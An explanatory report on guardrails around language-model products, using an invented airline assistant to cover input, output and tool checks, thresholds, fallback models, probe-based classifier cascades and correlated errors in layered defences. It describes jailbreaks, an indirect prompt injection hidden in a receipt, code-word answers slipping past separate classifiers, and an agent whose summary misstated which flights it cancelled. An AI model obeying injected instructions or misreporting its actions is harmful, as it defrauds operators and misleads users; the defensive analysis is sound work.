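# Guardrails around large language models and the verification of the whole system before release

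## What guardrails are and what is verified before release

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies and public bodies build these models into products such as customer assistants and search tools. A guardrail is a component that the product's builders put outside the model to check, change or block what enters or leaves it, such as a user's message, a document, a command to another program or an answer to the user. Some guardrails are a few lines of ordinary code, such as a rule that rejects any refund above $100. Others are classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories.

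*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews guardrails against jailbreaks, which are messages that an attacker crafts to get a model past its own safety rules. It treats a guardrail as a function that takes the user's prompt, the model's response or the model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock apology instead of the response. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes two familiar examples, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, as filters around a model, which sort prompts and answers into predefined categories such as self-harm or hate speech.

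Safety training changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the many numbers on which its behaviour depends. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. The model then refuses some requests on its own. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) points out that this adds no overhead per answer, whereas external guardrails bring additional model calls, delay and engineering work. External guardrails give a company more control, because it can update them without retraining anything and can put them around a rented model that it could not retrain. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) states, without giving a count, that most production systems put separate guard models on inputs and outputs.

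Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content. They therefore use two separate measures. The pass-guardrail rate is the share of adversarial attempts that the guardrail alone lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that obtain a harmful result from the guarded model. An attack that passes an input filter but is refused by the model counts towards the first rate and not the second. So the attack success rate can be very low even with a weak filter, because the model itself refuses nearly everything.

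A perfect guardrail is not possible for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a program can block all forbidden outputs and no others if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. (If it wrongly blocked only finitely many, listing those as exceptions would make it perfect.) The theorem has limited practical reach because it does not establish how often errors occur, and some policies can still be enforced exactly. A $100 cap on refunds is one such policy, though nobody knows how to write a rule like "Never mislead a customer" as an algorithm.

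### How to score a yes-or-no check

Since errors will occur, builders have to count them. A check that either flags a message or lets it through has four possible outcomes. Here are invented figures for a filter that has sorted 1,000 test messages, 100 of them unacceptable:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable message (100) | 90 correct flags | 10 misses |
| Acceptable message (900) | 45 false positives | 855 correct passes |

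Recall is the share of unacceptable items that the filter flags, which here is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags, which is 45 / (45 + 855), or 5 percent. Each rate uses only one row of the table, and either is easy to perfect on its own. For example, a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100 percent.

Most classifiers return a score, and the builder picks a threshold above which the filter acts. Lowering the threshold stops more bad messages but also more good ones, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Both rates depend on case-by-case judgments of which messages are unacceptable, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them. To estimate what proportion of flags will be correct in daily use, the builder also needs the base rate, which is the share of all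 traffic that is unacceptable.

### The model and the system around it

A hypothetical airline builds a customer assistant that answers questions from the airline's policy documents, looks up bookings and can issue refunds of up to $100. The target model is the language model that the guardrails surround. In retrieval, a program searches the policy documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Tools are functions in other software that the model can call, in this case to look up bookings and issue refunds. An agent is a system in which a model calls tools and uses each result to decide what to do next. The whole system consists of the target model with its instructions, guardrails, retrieval, tools, permissions and interface, and the process for handing a customer to a human.

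Real products are built this way. The abstract of an engineer's talk at QCon San Francisco, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), describes a support agent that can trigger account actions. Code strips encoding tricks from incoming text before any model reads it, and classifiers then check both the customer's messages and the agent's drafts.

Suppose the airline picks a model with excellent scores on public benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. On Monday a passenger asks how long she has to change her ticket. The airline cut the period from 30 days to 14 last month, but nobody removed the old document from the search index. Retrieval supplies the old document, and the model summarises it accurately. On Tuesday the model calls the refund tool for $60. The payment server makes the refund, but its confirmation is lost and the model receives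 only an error message, so it calls the tool again. The passenger now has $120. The refund cap doesn't prevent this, because each call stays under it. On Wednesday somebody asks how to check in a hunting rifle. The model gives the correct procedure, but a filter that blocks talk of weapons replaces it with an apology.

Testing the model alone would have caught none of this, because such a test does not include the search index, the payment server or the filter. A better text filter would not have stopped Tuesday's refund either, because nothing in the conversation was objectionable. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) distinguishes guardrails on content from controls on what a system may execute, and treats the two as complementary.

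A failure similar to Monday's has already reached a tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out such requests after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but this did not affect the airline's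 liability.

A more recent case involves an assistant that can act. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a travel blog post, reports that a passenger asked Delta's assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant confirmed this, but the refund record she posted lists both flights and returns all 32,400 miles. This is one passenger's account, and the blogger is guessing that the request became a cancellation of the whole ticket somewhere between the model and the ticketing system. Testers of agents look for this kind of mismatch between what an agent reports and what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript of a test from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains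 a reservation.

Engineers usually check complicated systems by testing the parts and then the connections between them. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal from the American standards institute for a standard on AI testing, lists reasons why this works less well for AI systems. A model's behaviour is hard to predict, so testers cannot easily work out how it will affect the software built on it. The parts influence one another in several directions. People may also use the finished system differently from how the testers did. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* observes that much existing work on testing nonetheless concerns the safety of the underlying models.

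### Function, quality and risk

Before the airline lets passengers use the assistant, it needs to know whether the assistant does what the specification requires (function), whether its answers are good enough (quality), and how likely and how bad the harms are (risk). According to Anthropic's guide, Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, built its tests around a plainer version, "don't break things, do what I asked, do it well", which covers risk, function and quality respectively.

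These need separate checks because success on one can hide failure on another. Monday's answer was false, but it would score well for clarity. It would also score well for groundedness, the degree to which the documents supplied to the model support the answer, since it matched the outdated document exactly. Risk depends on the consequences of an error, which the other two measures don't cover. The airline can absorb an extra $60, while a passenger who believes a wrong answer about visas may end up stranded. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for testers in the British government, Boban (2025) therefore asks for more rigorous testing where the possible impact on people is greater.

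Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative test of a support agent that combines the three. A frustrated customer wants a refund. The test checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, called the refund tool for no more than $100 and sent a confirmation, and that the records end with the ticket resolved and the refund processed. A second language model grades the conversation for empathy, clarity and support in the policy documents. These checks are sensible, but Monday's answer would have passed as well supported. They also don't count refunds, so a run that paid the customer twice could pass. Real test suites have similar gaps because they cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

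Older engineering distinguishes verification from validation. Verification, as NIST defines it from the ISO 9000 standard, establishes that a product meets the requirements its builders worked to. Validation establishes that the product meets the requirements of its intended use, so it requires knowledge of the users and their circumstances that verification does not. If the airline specifies that answers must come from the policy documents, and those documents don't cover passengers who ask for a bereavement fare after flying, the assistant can pass verification and still give those passengers nothing useful.

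A system can also fail a test yet meet a user's needs. Anthropic describes a test from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which its model Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy, failed the test as written, and in Anthropic's judgement gave the customer a better solution. Whether that counts as a success depends on whose needs one validates against, since an airline might well want the loophole closed.

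The terms "testing" and "evaluation" do not have settled meanings yet. Boban uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model, while NIST uses "evaluation" as the general term and "testing" for one strictly specified, repeatable way of doing it. In August 2026, NIST published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and asked for comments on the definitions of these terms.

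### Before release and in live use

Offline evaluation tests a system on prepared or recorded cases before its answers reach real users. Online evaluation measures it in live use, for instance by releasing it to a few customers first or by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, draws the line differently and counts reactive simulations as online even when no customer takes part. Usually, offline tests catch known kinds of failure before release, and online measurement picks up new kinds of failure and changes in what users ask, as described in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026).

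Offline results may not reliably predict online ones, for at least two reasons. One is that the system under test may differ from the system in use. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt depending on whether it is sent with no history or in a logged-in user's session. An assistant with access to a passenger's earlier conversations could be affected in the same way.

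The other reason is that users react. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, constructs an example with two models and 100 users for each. Both models give a usable reply to 90 percent of routine requests. On difficult requests the new model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the old one 30 percent, so the new model is never worse. But more of its routine replies are excellent, and an excellent reply encourages the user to try something difficult next. In the second round the old model therefore receives 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, and the new model receives 10 and 80. Their success rates in that round are

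old model: (80 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 90 = 83.3 percent

new model: (10 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.7) / 90 = 72.2 percent.

In Li's example, which uses invented numbers, the new model does better in a comparison on identical prompts, but the old one does better in an A/B test on this measure. The example shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is. Offline and online results can therefore disagree without either being wrong, because the two methods measure different quantities.

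Several kinds of evidence are available about guarded systems, each with different limits. Calculations show what follows from assumed error rates without requiring a system to test, and are only as good as those assumptions. Guardrail benchmarks measure recall and false positives on labelled examples, which may differ greatly from an airline's messages. Tests of function and answer quality examine the assembled system, but they cover only the cases in the suite and rely on graders that can themselves be wrong. A successful adversarial test proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that these attackers did not find one in the time they had. Field studies record what organisations did and where they struggled, but seldom whether their systems became safer as a result.

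Observing the live system comes closest to showing the airline what it wants to know, but only after passengers have encountered the failures. Anthropic credits this method with supplying "ground truth" on how agents actually perform and, in the same table, faults it for lacking ground truth for grading. Both points are fair, because the airline's logs will show that the assistant told a passenger she had 30 days, but someone has to know that the correct answer was 14 to recognize the error.

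## How guardrails are connected to a language model

A passenger tells the airline's assistant that her flight on Friday left five hours late and that she had to buy dinner at the airport. She attaches the receipt and asks for $60 back. The assistant then has to search the policy documents, look up her booking, issue a refund and write an answer. The airline can put a check before, during or after each of these steps.

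### Where a check can sit

An input check runs on the passenger's message before it reaches the model. It can screen for jailbreaks, or mask a card number that she pasted in by mistake. Blocking a message at this stage takes little compute because, as Wang and colleagues note, the model never has to run. But an input check must classify a question without the answer, and some alarming questions, such as how to check in a hunting rifle, have harmless answers.

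Retrieval then adds the airline's rules on delays, and the text of the receipt also goes into the model's input. A dishonest passenger could submit a receipt with an instruction in tiny print to approve the maximum refund. Engineers call this an indirect prompt injection, and a check on the typed message alone would miss it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also read files, search results and memory, so text that a user never typed can trigger them. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described a narrower filter, which looked for indirect attacks only in passages that the developer had marked as documents. That filter would not check a receipt for hidden instructions if the airline's programmers forgot to mark it.

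Checks on documents can also catch honest mistakes. A rule that discards superseded policies would have prevented Monday's wrong answer about the 30 days.

As the model reads and writes, each of its layers produces activations, the intermediate numbers the model uses to compute the next piece of text. A check can read these too, but only if its builder has access to the model's internals. An airline that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so the company that runs the model would have to install the check.

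Next the model proposes a call to the refund tool, with a booking number and an amount. Before the call runs, ordinary software can check that the booking belongs to the logged-in passenger, that the flight was late, and that nobody has already refunded the meal. TrueFoundry, which sells software for controlling agents, points out that a call that fails such a check never executes. Another check can inspect the tool's output and remove, for example, another passenger's phone number before the output reaches the model.

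Guardrails on a model don't automatically cover an agent built on it. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building agents, a guardrail can act on user input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. Microsoft still labels agent guardrails a preview. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If a team put a violence filter on the model and then gave the agent a guardrail without one, nothing would filter violence. Some controls, including the one for groundedness, have no effect on agents even when the agent's guardrail contains them, so someone reading the agent's settings could easily believe that a check was running when it wasn't.

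An output check reads the draft answer. It can compare the draft with the delay policy, look for personal data, or confirm that the refund in the draft matches the one in the payment records.

Each check can look at a single message or at the conversation so far. Wang and colleagues distinguish checks on tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), on a whole prompt or response, and on a whole session. Suppose the passenger asks for $60 for dinner, then $70 for a taxi, then $80 for a hotel. Each request is under the $100 cap, but together they come to $210, and only a check with a record of the session can detect this. Such a check needs more computation as the conversation grows, because it has more text to process at every turn.

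### Rules, classifiers, language models and probes

Four kinds of checker can serve as guardrails. One is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the target model's activations instead of its text.

| Kind of checker | What it reads | Cost per check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Exact words, patterns, amounts | Almost none | Rewordings, and cases its author did not foresee |
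| Small classifier | Text | One run of a small model | Kinds of message absent from its training examples |
| Language model as checker | Text, together with a written policy | A further model call | Text that misleads the checking model too |
| Probe | The target model's activations | Almost none | Whatever a weighted sum of the activations does not reveal |

Rules suit the refund cap because they only have to compare an amount with $100. They work poorly when a check depends on meaning, as do some statistical tests that need little computation. Wang and colleagues describe early filters that measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. These filters caught attacks that end in a string of gibberish, but an attack written in ordinary sentences has ordinary perplexity and can pass.

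A language model can apply a policy written in plain English, and the airline can change the policy by editing a paragraph. It is the only one of the four that could apply an instruction such as "flag any promise about visas that the documents do not support" the same day. But it adds a model call to every check, and a passenger who can manipulate the assistant may be able to manipulate the checker too.

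Probes need little extra computation because the target model has already done most of it. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate checking model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

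### A toolkit and a product

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library from the chip company NVIDIA. A developer lists the checks, which the library calls rails, in a configuration file. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* divides them into five categories. Input, retrieval and output rails run at the points described above, execution rails check tool calls and their results, and dialog rails keep a conversation on a planned course. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. One sample configuration uses an 8-billion-parameter safety model to check the input and output of a 70-billion-parameter target model, and a second 8-billion-parameter model to keep users on topic.

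Slack, the workplace messaging service, says it protects its AI features with content thresholds meant to prevent invented answers, safety instructions in the prompt, model input arranged to make prompt injection harder, a filter for phishing links, a check on the output's format, and content filters. The instructions and the arrangement of the input are not guardrails in the sense used here, because they influence the model without checking anything.

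Slack lets a customer's administrator change only the content filters. The default setting is meant to block prompt attacks, hate speech and similar material, and "Maximum" also blocks attempts to profile particular employees. "None" switches these filters off but leaves the other protections on. Slack offers the choice partly because the filters can block legitimate work, such as a search for security information. Customers therefore run three different systems, depending on the setting, and testing one doesn't show how the other two behave.

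### Thresholds and what follows a flag

A builder can choose a classifier's threshold by first deciding how many innocent users it may wrongly refuse. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks it stopped. Using the same refusal rate makes the classifiers comparable, but an airline would do better to set its threshold using its own passengers' messages, which probably mention weapons in luggage more often than WildChat does.

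The names of settings are a poor guide to what they do. In Microsoft's Foundry documentation, the "Low" threshold flags the most content, everything of low severity and above, but the same table lists it as the least restrictive. "High" flags only the most severe content and is labelled "most restrictive". The airline can check which description is right by testing a mildly violent sentence on each setting.

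Blocking is the simplest response to a flag and often the worst for an honest user. The alternatives depend on what is wrong:

- The system can redact part of the text, for example by replacing a card number with asterisks, and let the rest through.
- It can ask the model to write the answer again, with a note on what was wrong. This takes another generation and another check, so the builder has to limit the number of attempts.
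- It can hand the conversation to an employee, which makes sense for a disputed refund but not for thousands of messages an hour.
- It can record the flag and do nothing else. Microsoft calls this "annotate" and offers it for models but not for agents.

Slack may block or modify a request or an answer. If someone asks Slack's assistant to name their least productive colleague, it declines and may suggest a different question.

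### Falling back to another model

In 2026 Anthropic added another option, passing the flagged request to a different model. Its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, covers Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all of which have safety classifiers that can decline a request. When a request is declined, the developer's program receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and a general category for other harms.

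For most of these models, a developer can have Anthropic's servers retry a declined request on another model. The default setting uses the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of request. The developer can instead name up to three models, which the servers try in order. Anthropic recommends no fallback for attempts to extract hidden reasoning, so those requests stay declined under the default setting. In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on unless the user turns it off, but developers using the API have to request it.

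The replacement model is usually weaker. For instance, when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which Anthropic says cannot give a malicious user as much help. A biology student whom the classifier flags by mistake still gets an answer, so false positives do less harm than they would if the system refused, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify.

If the classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written. If the answer isn't streamed, the fallback model starts again without seeing the first attempt. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation normally go straight to the fallback model. A tester who compares "Fable 5" with another product may therefore be partly measuring Opus. For this reason, Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute,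 records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

Fallback can also fail without producing an error. If the second model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, which counts as a successful response, so a monitoring system that tracks only errors won't detect a rise in refusals. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so a developer has to configure those separately. Only a classifier can trigger the fallback, so if the model itself writes "I can't help with that", the user gets that answer.

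### Delay, streaming and broken checks

Suppose that the airline's input check takes 100 milliseconds, the model takes 1,500 to write an answer, and the output check takes 200. Wang and colleagues define the extra delay of a guardrail as the response time with it minus the response time without it. If each step waits for the one before, the total is

100 + 1,500 + 200 = 1,800 ms, an extra delay of 300 ms.

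If the input check runs beside the generation, the slower of the two sets the pace:

max(100, 1,500) + 200 = 1,700 ms, an extra delay of 200 ms.

When the input check runs in parallel with the model, it adds no delay as long as it finishes first. An input check that took 2,000 milliseconds would add 500 milliseconds, on top of the output check's 200. The refund request needs at least three runs of the model: one to request the booking, one to request the refund and one to write the answer. With both checks on every run, the checks add a total of 900 milliseconds over three runs in the sequential arrangement and 600 in the parallel one.

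In NeMo Guardrails, the parallel arrangement is called speculative generation. If the input check finishes first and finds a problem, the toolkit cancels the model's run. If the model finishes first, the toolkit holds the answer until the check is done. The operator pays for text generated in response to requests that are then blocked, but this loss is small if 2 percent of requests are unsafe, as in NVIDIA's illustration. The feature is experimental and doesn't work with streamed answers. If streaming is on, the toolkit reverts to the sequential order and issues a warning.

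If the assistant can use tools, the airline should hold tool calls until the input check has finished, because a refund that has already reached somebody's bank account can't be discarded like an unread answer. Checks that edit text can also cause problems when they run in parallel. If one masks a card number while another is reading the original, the result can depend on which finishes first, and NVIDIA recommends running such checks in sequence.

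Streaming shows the user an answer as the model writes it, so the user may start reading before an output check has covered the whole answer. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a compromise in which the toolkit collects and checks 200 tokens at a time. Each check after the first also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. This catches a bad sentence that straddles the boundary, but may miss one whose meaning depends on something 300 tokens earlier.

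By default, the toolkit sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the model writes 200 tokens a second, the passenger sees the first words after one second, or after 1.2 seconds if the airline chooses to check first. The default saves 0.2 seconds but lets her read "I have refunded $600" before the toolkit checks it. The toolkit can still stop the rest of the answer, but she may already have taken a screenshot.

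A check can also crash or time out. A system that fails open then lets traffic through, and one that fails closed stops it. As of October 2024, Microsoft's filter failed open, so a request went through unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow. The developer could find out only by looking for an error message in the response. One integration from Fiddler, which sells monitoring and guardrails for AI systems, blocks a request by default if it cannot reach Fiddler's server, but lets the request pass if a check inside the server fails to finish.

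The airline can reasonably handle a filter outage differently for different tasks. A refund can wait ten minutes while somebody restarts the filter, but a passenger who wants to know her gate probably cannot. Testers have to switch the checks off deliberately, because tests on a healthy system never run the code that handles an outage.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues give an unusually complete account of how several of these pieces fit together in a system Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful and acceptable in this area, guides the generation of artificial training examples for the system's classifiers.

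The previous version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Neither received both, so an attacker could ask the model to answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. The new exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone, then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time in the context of the prompt. It stores its earlier computation so that it needn't start again with every batch. The researchers reused the old input classifier for this, having found that it could do the job. People who attacked both versions found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange classifier, but it needed about 50 percent more computation because it applied a larger model to the answers.

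The researchers reduced the computation needed by using a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger and more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the first stage can have a very low threshold for flagging. A miss in the first stage matters more, because the second stage never checks what the first lets through.

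Let running the second-stage classifier on all traffic cost 1. The first stage costs about a third as much and sees everything, and it escalates about 10 percent of the traffic, so the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 total, or 77 percent. The paper reports a saving of a factor of 5.4 over the original exchange classifier, but a factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that these rounded figures imply.

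Since most of the remaining cost lies in the first stage, the obvious next step is to replace that stage with something nearly free. The researchers used a probe. At each token it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

z = w · a + b, and P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *a* is the list of activations from all layers, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *z* the raw score.

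Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore weighted the training penalty at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's score. If three tokens have scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8 percent of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation incurs a heavy one.

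They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd word would not set off an alarm. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives older tokens gradually less weight, so it needs to store only one number.

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

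final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

With a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1, the final score is 0.65, so the classifier lowers the probe's score without cancelling it. This combination, called an ensemble, works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Combining two text classifiers helps less because they are more alike. In the experiments behind these findings, the researchers chose the weights using the same data on which they reported the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well, so the finding probably doesn't depend on the tuning.

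On live traffic the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges. If the probe costs nothing, the whole system costs 0.055 on the scale above, and 0.43 / 0.055 is about 8, which matches the saving that the paper reports over the earlier cascade. The paper gives these computing costs, with the previous generation of classifiers set at 100:

| System | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
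| Exchange classifier | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 |
| Probe with escalation to an ensemble | 3.5 |

An airline with a rented model can't add its own probe, but it can still build a cascade from a cheap text classifier and an expensive language model. How much money this saves depends on how much of the airline's traffic the classifier passes to the language model.

### Limiting what the system can do

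All the text checks described so far depend on recognising something bad. The airline can also limit the damage when they fail by applying the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. For example, the booking tool can take the passenger's identity from her login and ignore any name the model supplies, so that no jailbreak can make it show her another passenger's booking.

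The $100 refund cap works in the same way if the payment server enforces it. If the cap appears only in the model's instructions, an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it. A cap on each call also doesn't limit the total, so an attacker who controls the model could call the tool 50 times and collect $5,000. The airline could add limits of $100 per booking and $2,000 per day for the whole assistant, with staff handling every refund after a limit is reached. It would then know the most it could lose through this tool in a day without having to estimate how well its filters work.

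Preventing Tuesday's double refund requires a different restriction. The system can give each refund request a unique number and reuse that number when it retries the request. If the payment server receives the same number twice, it returns the result of the first payment instead of paying the passenger her $60 again. This works without anyone having to detect anything suspicious in the conversation.

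The system can wait for a person to confirm actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Whether this catches a mistake depends on what that person sees. When the Delta passenger asked to cancel only her outbound flight, the assistant's summary was apparently correct, but the refund record covered both flights. A confirmation button under that summary would not have helped her, but a screen that the ticketing system generated from the actual command might have, because it would have listed both flights for cancellation. Confirmation is also less useful when people see it too often, because an employee who approves 300 refunds a day will soon stop reading them.

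Restrictions like these have drawbacks. A passenger with a valid claim for $140 has to wait for an employee, whom the airline has to pay. The restrictions also don't prevent a $60 refund to someone who isn't entitled to it, or an answer that gives the wrong deadline. The airline still depends on checks that sometimes miss those errors.

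## What calculation shows about filter errors and test sizes

The airline can answer some questions about its filters with arithmetic alone, and the answers often differ a lot from what people would guess.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The input filter has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, so it flags

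100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful messages and

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 acceptable messages.

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or 0.9 percent. For a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

share of flags that are correct = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

Better recall would hardly help. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful messages, 99 percent of its flags would still be wrong, because acceptable messages outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 percent helps more, since the filter then flags about 500 acceptable messages and 16 percent of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag at most about one in 10,500 acceptable messages.

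On a test set in which half the messages are harmful, 99 percent of the same filter's flags are correct. A vendor can truthfully report that figure for the test set, but the airline can't use it to predict what share of its own flags will be correct.

A filter can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Among the messages it lets through, only 5 in 989,906 are harmful, or about 1 in 198,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 before filtering. The effect of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If the airline blocks every flagged message, it blocks 9,999 harmless messages along with 95 harmful ones. If employees spend two minutes on each flag, they need about 336 hours. In a cascade, the false alarms only use some computing time.

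The false positive rate also changes with the traffic. Anthropic found that the first version of the classifiers later improved by Cunningham and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one public test set and 26 percent in another, more specialised one. The same filter could therefore have very different false positive rates at an airline and at a chemical supplier.

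The base rate is harder to estimate. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 messages has a 37 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. Reading only the flagged messages takes much less work, but it doesn't reveal the harmful ones that the filter missed.

### Adding a second check

Builders often respond to misses by adding more checks, which is called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument for it. If ten protections each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. But if one attack in a hundred has a feature that defeats every protection, they all fail together at least 1 percent of the time, however many the builder adds.

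For two checks that read the same message, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the checks miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of harmful messages and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both checks miss 10 percent, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table also shows the false positives of two checks that each flag 1 percent of acceptable messages, when the system blocks anything that either check flags:

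| Correlation between the two checks' errors | Harmful messages that both miss | Acceptable messages that at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 1.99% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 (same cases) | 10% | 1% |

If the checks make independent errors, adding the second removes 90 percent of the misses and almost doubles the false positives. Five such checks would flag 4.9 percent of acceptable messages. If the airline instead blocked a message only when both checks flagged it, it would block only 0.01 percent of acceptable messages but let through 19 percent of harmful ones.

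Checks can have correlated errors even if they have nothing in common, because some messages are harder to classify than others. Suppose a fifth of harmful messages are hard, and each check misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each check then misses 10 percent of harmful messages overall. Even if the checks' errors on the hard messages are independent, a quarter of those messages get past both. That is 5 percent of all harmful messages, five times the 1 percent obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

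Measurements of real checks have produced similar numbers. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran several checks on 560 agent actions that a guardrail ought to block. Two language models each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1 percent, but both missed 5.2 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4 percent that independence predicts. Adding the rules to that model therefore caught more actions than adding the second model did, even though the rules missed more on their own.

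A builder who chooses checks by their individual scores could easily choose wrongly. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any three of the language models had all missed.

The 1.3 percent figure is unreliable for several reasons. It comes from only seven joint misses, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.5 and 2.6 percent, and Yang states that the data do not establish independence. The original rules missed 53 percent of the actions in an area they did not cover. Nobody in the experiment adapted attacks to the checks, whereas a real attacker would look for actions that pass both.

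The figures also depend on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's models often answered "review", which refers the action to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4 percent if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8 percent if it didn't. The airline can use the lower figure only if an employee looks at the referral before the refund goes out.

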